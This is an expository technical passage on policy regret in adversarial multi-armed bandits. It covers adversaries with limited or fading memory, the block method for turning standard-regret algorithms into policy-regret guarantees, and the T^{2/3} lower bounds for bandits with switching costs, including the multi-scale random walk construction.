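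By contrast, Malik, Li and Singh (2022) note in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* that earlier work achieved sublinear policy regret against fixed actions whenever m grows more slowly than T, although the bounds increase with m. Whether sublinear policy regret is achievable therefore depends on whether m/T tends to zero.

A learner can achieve sublinear regret even against an adversary that remembers the whole game (m = T), if the adversary uses its memory in certain restricted ways. Malik and colleagues review work on "rotting" bandits, in which an action's loss depends only on how often the learner has played that action, and rises with that number. This could describe workers who get tired and make more mistakes as they repeat a task. Learners can achieve sublinear regret in this setting even compared with the best sequence of actions. Playing one action doesn't raise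 the loss of any other, so bad early choices can't force high losses for the rest of the game.

### Memory that fades

The adversary may also never forget anything completely, but give old actions less and less weight. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, the adversary keeps a running summary of the learner's strategies. In each round, it multiplies the old summary by γ, a number below 1, and adds (1 − γ) times a numerical description of the learner's latest strategy. A small change in the summary can cause only a small change in the adversary's response.

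If the learner repeats one strategy for n rounds, the summary comes within 2γⁿ of what it would be if the learner had always played that strategy. Getting within 0.001 takes 73 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 757 rounds for γ = 0.99. The effective memory is about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 and 100 rounds respectively. For a fixed γ, this condition permits policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the paper's structured games.

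Fading would not be enough without the smooth response. If γ = 0.5 and the two actions are represented by the numbers 0 and 1, the summary written in binary lists every action the learner has taken, latest first. The first action is always the last digit. Its contribution halves every round but never disappears, so an adversary that could react strongly to that digit could punish a bad first action forever.

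In *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) study fading memory when the learner chooses from a continuous range, such as the settings of a controller. The losses are convex and change smoothly with the history, and the learner sees the whole loss function after each round. If the influence of a decision is multiplied by ρ each round, their measure of memory is the sum of s × ρ^s over all delays s. This equals ρ/(1 − ρ)², which is 90 for ρ = 0.9 and 9,900 for ρ = 0.99. For any fixed ρ below 1, policy regret grows as √T, and they prove a matching lower bound for the worst case.

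In repeated games, an opponent with a long memory can look like one with a short memory. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) constructs an opponent that looks only at the previous round but still forces linear regret. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two extra moves, which it uses as signals to itself. In round 1, it plays one signal if the learner is more likely to defect than cooperate, and the other otherwise. In round 2, it uses the signal to decide whether to copy the learner's first action or do the opposite. From round 3 on, it repeats its own last action.

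The opponent chooses its signal so that it defects for the rest of the game if the learner plays its more likely first action, and cooperates otherwise. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at least 0.125 more per round, on average, than it would have by always playing the better action. Under the definition of memory used for bandits, this opponent has unlimited memory, because the learner's loss even in round 500 depends on its first action.

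Liu and colleagues exclude such opponents by requiring their memory to fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the opponent's probability of taking any given action can differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^{L+1}), which approaches 1 as L grows. The researchers call this condition "almost necessary". Sublinear regret is then possible if the comparison strategies also have fading memory and change slowly, although the general method involves an optimization problem that may be intractable.

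*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* caps the adversary's total reactions at about √T. The adversary need not forget past actions, nor must their influence fade, but the cap rules out the adversary in the impossibility proof, whose reactions add up to T − 1. The paper bounds standard regret, but under this cap its bounds also limit policy regret. Replacing the learner's real history with that of a fixed action changes the fixed action's total loss by at most the size of the cap, so policy regret exceeds standard regret by at most order √T.

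## The 2012 block method for limited memory

Against an adversary that remembers only the last m actions, a mistake stops affecting the losses after m rounds. A learner can therefore find out an action's long-run loss by repeating it for more than m rounds. Arora and colleagues used this fact to convert any bandit algorithm with a guarantee on standard regret, called the base algorithm, into a learner with a guarantee on policy regret. Merhav and colleagues' 2002 method also repeated one action throughout each block of rounds, but it was a single algorithm rather than a general conversion, and it needed full information.

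### Repeating one action per block

The learner fixes a block length τ and divides the T rounds into consecutive blocks of τ rounds. In each block it does the following:

1. It draws one action from the base algorithm.
2. It plays that action in all τ rounds. The base algorithm receives no feedback during the block and does not change.
3. It calculates the average loss over the block and passes this single number to the base algorithm, which updates once, as if it had played one round.

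The base algorithm thus plays a shorter game of about T/τ rounds, in which the losses are block averages. This can reverse which action appears better, as longer stretches did in the game of C and D. With blocks of 47 rounds, C has an average loss of about 0.213 after a block of D, while D averages about 0.587 after a block of C. C now appears better to the base algorithm, which still only minimizes standard regret.

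### Proof of the bound

Suppose the base algorithm's standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J) against any adaptive adversary, where R(J) never decreases as J grows. If τ is larger than m, the learner's policy regret is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

To see why, let J be the number of complete blocks, which is T/τ rounded down, and let y be any fixed action.

The term τ × R(T/τ) is the part of the bound due to learning. The base algorithm's guarantee applies to average losses, so we multiply it by τ to get total losses. The learner therefore loses at most τ × R(J) more than it would have by playing y instead of its own action in each block, with its actions in all earlier blocks unchanged.

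The term Tm/τ accounts for the adversary's memory. Policy regret compares the learner with playing y from round 1, rather than playing y after the learner's actual earlier blocks. The losses under these two histories are the same from round m + 1 of a block onward, because the current action and the m actions before it are all y in both cases. In each of the first m rounds of the block, the losses can differ by at most 1. The total difference is therefore at most m per block, or Jm over all blocks, which is at most Tm/τ.

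The final τ covers the rounds left over when τ does not divide T. There are fewer than τ of them, and each adds at most 1.

In the base algorithm's shorter game, the average loss in a block can depend on the action in the previous block, because the adversary's memory reaches back into that block during the first m rounds. It can't depend on anything earlier, because τ is larger than m. The proof therefore requires the base algorithm to have a standard regret guarantee that holds against an adversary with a memory of one block. EXP3 has such a guarantee. This guarantee is enough for the proof, although on its own it allows very high policy regret.

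### Choosing the block length

Most bandit algorithms have a regret bound of the form R(J) = C × J^q, where C depends on the number of actions and q is between 0 and 1. Learning then contributes C × T^q × τ^{1−q} to the total bound, which rises with τ, while the adversary's memory contributes Tm/τ, which falls.

If τ grows as T^a, the regret from learning grows as T^{q + a(1−q)} and the regret from memory grows as T^{1−a}. The two exponents both equal 1/(2 − q) when a = (1 − q)/(2 − q). A smaller a would make the regret from memory grow faster, and a larger a would make the regret from learning grow faster. The method therefore turns regret of order J^q into policy regret of order T^{1/(2−q)}. For example, an exponent of 1/2 becomes 2/3, 2/3 becomes 3/4, and 3/4 becomes 4/5.

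To include the constants, Arora and colleagues set τ = C^{−1/(2−q)} × T^{(1−q)/(2−q)}. The cost of learning is then C^{1/(2−q)} × T^{1/(2−q)}, and the cost of memory is m times as much. Together they give a leading term of

(m + 1) × C^{1/(2−q)} × T^{1/(2−q)}.

This choice of τ does not depend on m, so the learner can use it without knowing how long the adversary remembers. The guarantee holds only if τ is larger than m.

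The learner needs to know T to set the block length. If it doesn't know T, it can start by guessing a short horizon, then double the guess and restart with a new block length each time it reaches the guessed horizon. For a T^{2/3} rate, summing the bounds over all the guesses multiplies the leading term by at most about 2.7.

### EXP3 with k actions

For EXP3, the paper uses the bound √(7Jk ln k), so C = √(7k ln k) and q = 1/2. The block length is then T^{1/3}/(7k ln k)^{1/3}, and the leading term is (m + 1) × (7k ln k)^{1/3} × T^{2/3}.

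With two actions, 7k ln k is about 9.70 and its cube root is about 2.133. Over a million rounds, T^{1/3} is 100 and T^{2/3} is 10,000. The learner therefore uses blocks of about 47 rounds, so EXP3 makes about 21,000 decisions instead of a million. The leading term of the bound is about 21,300 × (m + 1).

Against an adversary with a memory of 1, playing in blocks keeps policy regret to at most about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. In the game of C and D, ordinary EXP3's low standard regret implies a policy regret of at least 393,700 over the same number of rounds, so playing in blocks reduces policy regret by a factor of at least nine.

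Part of the constant comes from the 2002 analysis of EXP3. With Sato and Ito's newer bound, √(2Jk ln k), the same calculation gives blocks of 71 rounds and a leading term of about 14,000 × (m + 1). The algorithm in *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) removes the factor ln k from the bound. Its regret is at most 4√(kJ) + 1, even against an adaptive adversary, and the block method turns this into (m + 1) × (16k)^{1/3} × T^{2/3}. Removing ln k is mostly a theoretical gain, because the newer EXP3 bound stays below 4√(kJ) up to about 3,000 actions. For switching costs, Altschuler and Talwar had already obtained the same k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} rate by combining blocks with an older algorithm, according to *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*.

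The bound grows only in proportion to m + 1. Another approach is to treat every possible sequence of the last m actions as a separate state and learn what to do in each, but with ten actions and a memory of 10, there are ten billion sequences. Arora and colleagues note that an earlier approach by Maillard and Munos, from 2010, has bounds and running times that grow exponentially with m for this reason. The block method avoids this by competing only with fixed actions, for which the last m actions are always the same.

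### When the learner knows m

If the learner knows m, it can leave the first m losses of each block out of the average. In the remaining rounds, the adversary remembers only the current block's action, so the average does not depend on earlier blocks. The base algorithm then faces an oblivious adversary, so it only needs a guarantee against oblivious adversaries.

The learner can also choose a better block length. The bound becomes (τ − m) × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ, since the base algorithm's guarantee now covers only τ − m rounds per block, and the other m rounds add at most m to the regret. For q = 1/2, the main part is at most

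C√(Tτ) + Tm/τ.

Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives C√T/(2√τ) = Tm/τ², so the best block length is τ = (2m/C)^{2/3} × T^{1/3}. At this length, the cost of learning is 2^{1/3} × C^{2/3} × m^{1/3} × T^{2/3}, and the cost of memory is half as large. With EXP3, the sum is about

1.89 × m^{1/3} × (7k ln k)^{1/3} × T^{2/3}.

Arora and colleagues instead choose the block length that makes the two terms of the bound equal, which gives a factor of 2 rather than 1.89. With either choice, the bound grows as m^{1/3} instead of m + 1. The table gives the leading terms for two actions and a million rounds.

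| Memory m | Bound if m is unknown (blocks of 47) | Block length if m is known | Bound if m is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,300 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 42,700 | 74 | 40,300 |
| 10 | 234,600 | 345 | 86,800 |
| 100 | none | 1,603 | 187,100 |

For m = 1, knowing the memory length hardly changes the bound. For m = 10, it lowers the bound by a factor of 2.7. For m = 100, blocks of 47 rounds are shorter than the adversary's memory, so the proof does not apply. The row for m = 0 shows how much larger the bound is when the learner uses blocks against an oblivious adversary. If the learner knew this about the adversary, it could run EXP3 without them.

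A learner that doesn't know m can still protect itself by using longer blocks than the standard tuning recommends. With blocks of 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 99,500 + 1,000m, which is lower than the bound for blocks of 47 when m is at least 4. It is more than twice as high if m = 1 but less than half as high if m = 10, and it still applies if m = 100.

The known-m bound is sublinear whenever m grows more slowly than T. Dividing it by T bounds the average regret per round by about 1.89 × (7k ln k)^{1/3} × (m/T)^{1/3}, which tends to zero exactly when m/T does. The block length exceeds m when m is below 4T/(7k ln k), which is true for large T if m/T tends to zero. The leftover τ rounds also make up a share of the game that tends to zero. No weaker condition on m is possible, because an adversary whose memory is a fixed fraction of T can force linear regret. The standard tuning for unknown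 m requires m to grow more slowly than T^{1/3}.

However, the average regret falls slowly. With two actions, it is about 4.03 × (m/T)^{1/3}, so the game has to last about 65,500 times as long as the adversary's memory to bring it down to 0.1.

### Convex, linear and submodular bandits

The method also works when there are too many actions to try one by one, if the losses have structure that a base algorithm can use. In bandit convex optimization, the learner chooses a point in a d-dimensional convex set, such as a price or an oven temperature and baking time, and the loss is convex in that point. In linear bandits, the loss is linear. In submodular bandits, the learner chooses a subset of k items, and adding an item raises the loss by less, or lowers it by more, as the set grows. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) gives the example of a chocolate maker choosing which products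 to offer, where economies of scale make each further product cheaper to add.

In 2012, the best suitable base algorithms for these settings had regret bounds that grew faster than √J. The table compares the rates in Arora and colleagues' paper with the rates the same formula gives for newer base algorithms. It omits the factor m + 1, which appears in every policy regret bound, as well as other constants and logarithms.

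| Setting | Base algorithm in 2012 | Policy regret in 2012 | Base algorithm now | Policy regret now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | d × J^{3/4} | (dT)^{4/5} | d^{3/2} × √J | d × T^{2/3} |
| Linear | d × J^{2/3} | (dT)^{3/4} | d × √J | (dT)^{2/3} |
| Submodular | k × J^{2/3} | (kT)^{3/4} | k^{3/2} × √J | k × T^{2/3} |

For convex losses, the 2012 result relied on an algorithm that Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan published in 2005. Its constants are so large that when d, the width of the set, the steepness of the losses and m are all 1, the policy regret bound falls below T only after about 54 million rounds. Later work lowered the exponent, as Lattimore's history of the subject describes. Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2015 that √J is achievable in one dimension, but they didn't give an algorithm. The first polynomial-time algorithm to achieve √J in any dimension came in 2017, with a factor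 of d^{10.5}. In *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^{3/2}√n Regret*, Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) reduced this factor to d^{3/2}, up to logarithms. Their bound holds against adaptive adversaries, so the learner doesn't need to know m. It improves the rate but doesn't yet improve any practical guarantee, because it contains the fifth power of 100 times a logarithmic term, and that factor alone exceeds 10^16 at a million rounds.

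For linear losses, Arora and colleagues could already achieve T^{2/3}, but only if the learner knew m. Their base algorithm, by Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin, has a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries, as *Bias no more* (2020) also notes, so the learner had to discard the first m losses of each block. Later algorithms removed the restriction to oblivious adversaries. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) achieve d√J regret, up to logarithmic factors, against an adaptive adversary, even one that also falsifies some of the feedback within a fixed budget. For general action sets, their method establishes the rate but is impractical to run, because it needs a list of candidate actions that grows exponentially with d.

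For submodular losses, the 2012 rate came from an algorithm by Hazan and Kale. Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026) still compare against its J^{2/3} bound in *Bandit Online Submodular Minimisation Using Zeroth-Order Oracles*. However, Lattimore shows that any algorithm for convex bandits can handle submodular losses. The convex algorithm assigns each item a number between 0 and 1. The learner draws a random threshold and selects the items whose numbers are at least that high. If two items have the numbers 0.2 and 0.7, it selects both with probability 0.2, only the second with probability 0.5, and neither with probability 0.3. The average loss is a convex function of the numbers, known as the Lovász extension, and the random thresholds add regret of at most order √J. Combining this with Bakhtiari and colleagues' bound gives the last row of the table. In the block method, the learner draws one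 threshold per block, so its selection stays the same within the block.

All three results need a stronger condition than the one in the 2012 paper, which requires the losses to be convex, linear or submodular only in the current action. Suppose the learner picks a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is 0 if its *previous* number was a secret value and 1 otherwise. This loss does not depend on the current number, so it is convex and even linear in it. A learner has practically no chance of finding the secret value, but repeating that value from the start would have given almost no loss. The policy regret is therefore close to T, although the adversary has a memory of only 1. To rule out such losses, the loss has to be convex in an action that the learner repeats, because the block average is taken while the learner repeats the base algorithm's choice. The result for k actions does not need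 this condition, because EXP3 allows any losses between 0 and 1.

### Comparing with more than one fixed action

A fixed action can be a weak standard of comparison. Suppose action A loses 0 per round in the first half of the game and 1 per round in the second half, and action B does the opposite. Either action loses T/2 over the whole game, but switching from A to B halfway loses nothing.

Arora and colleagues extend their bound to comparison sequences that switch at most s times, where s does not grow with T. The base algorithm needs a regret guarantee against such sequences in its own game. The proof is the same except in blocks where the comparison sequence switches partway through. There are at most s of these blocks, and each adds at most τ to the regret, so the bound becomes τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + (s + 1)τ.

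EXP3.S, a variant of EXP3 for changing comparisons, has the required guarantee and gives a leading term of (m + 1) × (7ks ln(kT))^{1/3} × T^{2/3}. For two actions, a million rounds and five switches, this is about 100,500 × (m + 1), nearly five times the leading term for comparison with a fixed action. The learner uses blocks of about 10 rounds so that it can respond to changes, and the bound exceeds T if m is 9 or more.

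The comparison can't become much more flexible than this. Malik and colleagues show that an adversary with limited memory can make it impossible to compete efficiently with every sequence of actions. Their construction uses a random sequence of m − 1 actions. With two actions and m = 21, there are more than a million such sequences.

The block method also extends to swap regret, which compares the learner with versions of itself that replace each action according to a fixed rule. With two actions, C and D, there are four rules: keep both, exchange them, always play C (replace D with C and leave C unchanged), or always play D. Since the rules include always playing any one action, low swap regret implies low ordinary regret. As with ordinary regret, the standard definition applies the rule only to the current action, while the policy version applies it to the whole history and lets the adversary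 react.

If the base algorithm has swap regret of at most R(J), the learner's policy swap regret is again at most τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ. Arora and colleagues omit the proof, but it follows from the earlier argument with one change. The learner repeats one action within a block, so the swap rule replaces it with a single action throughout the block. After the first m rounds of the block, the adversary remembers only the replacement, regardless of what came before the block, and the rest of the argument is the same.

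### Whether the method is optimal

The game of C and D shows that unmodified EXP3 has no sublinear bound on policy regret, even when the adversary has a memory of 1. Arora and colleagues did not know whether blocks were necessary, and had suggested that EXP3 might have a useful bound without them when the adversary's memory is limited. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) constructs losses with limited memory for which every learner with sublinear standard regret has linear policy regret, so replacing EXP3 with another standard algorithm would not help.

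Better base algorithms cannot improve on T^{2/3} within the block method, because their regret is at least of order √J in the worst case and the formula turns an exponent of 1/2 into 2/3. It was harder to find out whether some other method could do better. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues soon tried a different design, in which the learner tests every action for a short stretch at random times within each block and plays the action that Hedge picks from the estimates in the remaining rounds. This design handles losses that drift over time, but its rate is also T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors.

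Much later, *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* proved that simple blocks are slightly suboptimal when the adversary only penalizes switches. In 2012, the best known lower bound was still √T, so the gap could have been much larger, and Arora and colleagues thought it conceivable that algorithms designed specifically for policy regret would do better.

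## 2013 to 2014: the lower bound for bandits with switching costs

Two papers raised the lower bound for bandits with switching costs from √T to T^{2/3}, up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the rate that playing in blocks achieves. In both papers, the adversary hides the better action inside a random walk, so the learner can find it only by switching.

### Two actions on one random walk

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues need only two actions, A and B. The loss of A follows a random walk. In each round, the adversary adds a random step to the previous loss, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss of B is the same walk, shifted up or down by T^{-1/3}:

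loss of A in round t = ξ_1 + ... + ξ_t

loss of B in round t = loss of A in round t + Z × T^{-1/3}

Here the ξ's are the steps, and Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The adversary draws all of them before the game, so it is oblivious apart from the penalty of 1 for each switch.

Over a million rounds, the gap between the actions is 0.01. While the learner stays with one action, its loss changes from round to round by a random step with mean 0, whichever action is better. The gap shows up only when the learner switches actions, because its loss then changes by a random step plus or minus 0.01. A single switch gives almost no evidence, since the step is typically a hundred times larger than the gap. The average over n switches has a typical error of 1/√n, so the learner needs about 10,000 switches, or T^{2/3}, to reduce the error to 0.01.

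Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, explain that the problem is difficult because a learner with bandit feedback can compare two actions only by switching between them, and every switch incurs a cost. With full information, it would see both losses and know the better action after round 1.

The learner therefore either makes 10,000 switches, which cost 10,000, or makes fewer and doesn't learn which action is better. In the second case, it plays the worse action in about half of the rounds and loses 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000. Both amounts are of order T^{2/3}.

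The player can either switch often enough to find the better action or play without knowing which one it is. If the gap between the actions is ε, the first option takes about 1/ε² switches, and the second adds about εT/2 to the regret. Increasing ε reduces the regret from switching but increases the regret from not knowing the better action. The adversary maximizes the smaller of the two, up to constants, by choosing ε of order T^{-1/3}, which makes both of order T^{2/3}.

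### From the dilemma to a bound

To make the argument exact, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compare the game in which A is better with the game in which B is better. They prove that the probability of any event, such as "the learner plays A in at least half of the rounds", differs between the two games by at most ε√S, where S is the expected number of switches. (The first action counts as a switch here.) A learner that rarely switches must therefore behave almost the same way in both games, so it does badly in at least one of them. On average over the two games, its regret is at least

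S/2 + (εT/8) × (1 − ε√S).

The first term covers the switching cost, and the second covers the extra loss from playing the worse action. With ε = T^{-1/3}, the sum is smallest when S is T^{2/3}/64, where it equals 15/128 × T^{2/3}. For a million rounds, this minimum is about 1,170.

This is an average over the adversary's random draws, so for any given learner at least one fixed sequence of losses is equally bad. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also wanted a sequence without very large steps. For every learner, at least 1 in 40 of the random sequences forces a regret of T^{2/3}/40, and at most 1 in 80 contains a step larger than √(3 ln t + 16) in some round t. Some sequence must therefore have high regret and no very large step. Their theorem accordingly states a lower bound of

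T^{2/3}/40,

or 250 for a million rounds. The block method's upper bound for the same game is about 42,700, so the constants are far apart even though the two bounds grow at the same rate.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues presented their bound as the first proof that bandit feedback can worsen the rate in T, even with only a few actions.

### Losses that leave the range from 0 to 1

The construction has the defect that its losses can drift far outside the range from 0 to 1 used in the standard theory. After t rounds, a random walk is typically about √t from where it started, so after a million rounds the losses may be near 1,000 or −1,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues assume only that all the possible losses in any single round lie within 2 of each other. An action's loss can change by up to √(3 ln t + 16) from one round to the next, or about 7.6 at the millionth round.

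It was not clear whether the T^{2/3} rate was a side effect of this wider range. Drift alone does not raise the rate. Without switching costs, a variant of EXP3 still achieves √T regret against drifting losses, up to logarithmic factors, if it learns from the change in its loss since the previous round instead of the loss itself. Subtracting the previous loss shifts the losses of all actions in a round by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same. But drift and switching costs together could still have been responsible, and the authors called the case of losses between 0 and 1 an "elusive open problem".

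Smaller steps can keep the walk within a fixed range, but they weaken the lower bound too much. If the steps have standard deviation σ, the learner needs about σ²/ε² switches to find the better action. Setting this equal to εT gives regret of order σ^{2/3} × T^{2/3}. An ordinary walk stays within a fixed range for T rounds only if σ is about 1/√T, which reduces the bound to T^{1/3}, below the existing √T bound.

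Reviewers of the paper also objected to the drift. One suggested steps of exactly +1 or −1, which would at least limit how far the losses can move in one round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replied that such steps do not work. With a gap of 0.01, a switch from A to B changes the loss by 1.01 or −0.99 if B is worse, and by 0.99 or −1.01 if B is better, so a single switch would reveal whether B is better. Steps from a normal distribution avoid this problem because they can take any value.

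### The multi-scale random walk

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, solved the problem by changing how the steps add up. In an ordinary walk, each value builds on the value one round earlier. Their walk can build on any earlier value:

W_0 = 0, and W_t = W_{ρ(t)} + ξ_t for t = 1, ..., T.

The parent of round t, written ρ(t), can be any earlier round, or 0 for the starting value. The steps ξ_t are again independent and normal with mean 0, now with standard deviation σ. Setting ρ(t) = t − 1 gives an ordinary random walk. If ρ(t) = 0 for every t, each value is a single step, so the values are independent noise.

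Dekel and colleagues choose a rule between these extremes. The parent of t is t minus the largest power of two that divides it, which is the same as changing the lowest 1 in t's binary form to a 0. Six is 110 in binary, so its parent is 100, or four. The parent of an odd round is the round just before it, while the parent of round 96 is round 64, because 32 is the largest power of two that divides 96. The steps span distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is why the authors call the process a multi-scale random walk.

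For T = 7, the parents form this tree:

```
0
├── 1
├── 2
│   └── 3
└── 4
    ├── 5
    └── 6
        └── 7
```

Each value of the walk is the sum of the steps on the path from 0 to that round:

| Round t | Binary | Parent | W_t | Cut at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 0 | ξ_1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 010 | 0 | ξ_2 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 011 | 2 | ξ_2 + ξ_3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | ξ_4 | 4 |
| 5 | 101 | 4 | ξ_4 + ξ_5 | 5, 6 |
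| 6 | 110 | 4 | ξ_4 + ξ_6 | 6 |
| 7 | 111 | 6 | ξ_4 + ξ_6 + ξ_7 | 7 |

The last column lists the rounds from t onward whose parent comes before t. Dekel and colleagues call this set the cut at t.

### Depth and width

Whether a parent rule is suitable depends on its depth and width. The depth is the largest number of steps in any W_t, and the width is the size of the largest cut. Both are 3 in the table.

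The depth controls how far the walk drifts, because a sum of d independent steps has standard deviation σ√d. The width controls how much the learner can find out from one switch. If it switches in round t, every round in the cut at t builds on a round from before the switch, so the learner can use each of them to compare its new action with its old one. A good rule for the adversary keeps both numbers small. For a million rounds, the three rules compare as follows:

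| Parent rule | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(t) = t − 1 (ordinary walk) | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| ρ(t) = 0 (independent noise) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Delete the lowest 1 (multi-scale walk) | 19 | 20 |

The ordinary walk is too deep, so it drifts out of range, while independent noise never drifts but is too wide. With independent noise of σ = 1 and a gap of 0.01, a learner could play A for 100,000 rounds, switch once, play B for 100,000 rounds and compare the averages. The difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045, less than half the gap, so one switch would usually be enough to find the better action.

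Under the multi-scale rule, neither number exceeds log₂ T + 1. The depth satisfies this bound because each move from a round to its parent removes a 1 from the round number's binary form. That form has at most log₂ T + 1 digits, so the path reaches 0 within that many moves.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* bounds the width by treating each step as a stretch of rounds from parent to child. Stretches of length 2^j always start at multiples of 2^{j+1}, so stretches of the same length never overlap. Those of length 2, for example, run from 0 to 2, from 4 to 6 and from 8 to 10. At most one stretch of each length can therefore pass over a given round, and only log₂ T + 1 lengths are possible.

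### Keeping the losses in range

With k actions, the adversary picks the best action at random. In round t, every other action has a loss of 1/2 + W_t, and the best action has a loss of 1/2 + W_t − ε. Dekel and colleagues set

σ = 1/(9 log₂ T) and ε = σ × (k/T)^{1/3}.

With these values, the walk stays within 1/3 of its starting point for the whole game with probability at least 5/6. If a loss leaves [0, 1], the adversary replaces it with 0 or 1, whichever is closer. This clipping can only narrow the gap between the actions, so it reduces the expected regret by at most εT/6.

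For two actions and a million rounds, σ is about 0.0056. An ordinary walk with steps of this size would typically end about 5.6 from its start, but the multi-scale walk never has a standard deviation above 0.025. The gap is only 0.00007, but how easily it can be detected depends on its size relative to the steps. This ratio is 0.0126, close to the 0.01 of the earlier construction.

### Proof of the lower bound

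The proof compares k + 1 versions of the game. In version 0, all actions have the same loss. In version i, action i is better than the rest by ε. If the learner's observations are nearly the same in version i as in version 0, the learner plays action i about equally often in both. In version 0, each action gets only T/k rounds on average, so for most choices of the best action, the learner plays a worse action much of the time.

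The proof only needs to consider deterministic learners. A randomized learner is equivalent to a deterministic one chosen at random before the game, and the adversary's random losses force each deterministic learner to have high regret on average.

Dekel and colleagues use relative entropy to measure how well the learner's observations can distinguish two versions. It is zero if the observations have the same distribution in both versions, and it adds up over rounds. At round t, the learner has already seen its loss in the parent round, and its new loss equals that loss plus a fresh step, apart from any effect of the gap.

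- If it plays the same action in both rounds, the gap has no effect on the difference. The new loss has the same distribution in both versions, so the round adds nothing.
- If it plays action i in exactly one of the two rounds, the mean of the new loss differs by ε between version i and version 0. For normal distributions with standard deviation σ, this adds ε²/(2σ²).

A round can therefore add information about action i only if the learner switched to or from i after the parent round and no later than t. In other words, t must be in the cut at some such switch. No cut contains more than w rounds, where w is the width, so one switch yields at most w × ε²/(2σ²). If M_i is the expected number of switches to or from action i in version 0, the total is at most

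M_i × w × ε²/(2σ²).

Take the game of seven rounds, and suppose that the learner plays A in rounds 1 to 4 and B in rounds 5 to 7. Rounds 5 and 6 both build on round 4, so each gives the learner a noisy comparison of B with A. Round 7 builds on round 6, when it was already playing B, and tells it nothing more. The one switch yields two comparisons, which is the size of the cut at 5. (The first action counts as a switch too, because rounds 1, 2 and 4 compare A with the known starting value.)

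Pinsker's inequality bounds how much the probability of any event can differ between two versions of the game. The bound is the square root of half the relative entropy, which here is at most (ε/2σ) × √(w × M_i). With two actions, the probability of any event differs by at most (ε/σ) × √(w × M) between the version where A is better and the version where B is better, where M is the average number of switches in those two versions. Over a million rounds, this is about 0.056 × √M. If the learner averages no more than 78 switches, the difference is below one half. The learner then plays the worse action in at least a quarter of the rounds on average, which adds at least 17 to its regret before clipping. Switching more would give it more information but would add at least 78 in switching costs.

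For any number of actions, let M now be the expected number of switches in version 0. Expected regret is then at least

εT/3 − 2εT × (ε/σ) × √(M × log₂ T / k) + M.

The first term is the loss from the gap for a learner that learns nothing. Such a learner plays the wrong action in at least half of the rounds and loses εT/2, which the allowance for clipping reduces to εT/3. The second term limits how much the learner can reduce this loss by using what it finds out. Its factor of 2 also covers a possible difference between versions in the number of switches. The last term is the cost of switching.

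The learner's best choice of M makes this expression as small as possible, which leaves

εT/3 − ε⁴T² × log₂ T / (σ²k).

With the chosen values of ε and σ, the first part equals k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}/(27 log₂ T), and the second part is a third of that. Subtracting the second part from the first leaves more than k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}/(50 log₂ T).

The calculation assumes that the learner never makes more than εT switches. If it might, one can modify it to stay with its current action after that many. By then it has already paid εT for switching, and staying put costs at most another εT over the rest of the game, so the change at most doubles its regret. The bound for every learner is therefore half as large:

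k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} / (100 log₂ T),

provided that T is at least 6 and at least k.

### The size of the bound

This lower bound matches the upper bound from playing in blocks in both T and k, up to the logarithm. By a rough calculation, the learner needs on the order of k × σ²/(wε²) switches to test k actions. Setting this equal to εT gives regret of order (k × σ²/w)^{1/3} × T^{2/3}. The cube root of k appears because the learner has to spread its switches over all the actions. Since σ is of order 1/log T and w is of order log T, the smaller steps contribute a factor of (log T)^{-2/3} and the width contributes (log T)^{-1/3}, which together give the factor 1/log T. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* later found the exact power of the logarithm.

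The bound matters for its rate, since its value is small in games of ordinary length. For two actions and a million rounds, it guarantees a regret of at least about 6. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound of √(kT)/20, which still holds with switching costs because they can only add to the learner's loss, gives 71. The new bound exceeds the older one only after about 400 trillion rounds. Regret in shorter games may still be much higher than the older bound, since the new bound's proof does not optimize the constant.

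### Costlier switches

If each switch costs c instead of 1, ignorance costs the learner the same as before, but finding the best action costs c times as much. The adversary can then afford a larger gap. Dekel and colleagues multiply ε by c^{1/3} and obtain a lower bound of order

c^{1/3} × k^{1/3} × T^{2/3},

up to logarithmic factors, for T larger than c × k and 6c. The block method has a matching upper bound if the learner uses longer blocks when switches cost more. Making switches eight times as expensive therefore only doubles the regret, because the learner responds by switching less.

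Switching costs are small enough to ignore once c falls to about √(k/T), the point at which the formula gives the ordinary rate of √(kT). For two actions and a million rounds, this threshold is about 0.0014, so even a cost of 0.01 per switch is above it. When c reaches about T/k, the bound is of order T, and the learner can do little better than pick an action and stay with it.

### Regret and the number of switches

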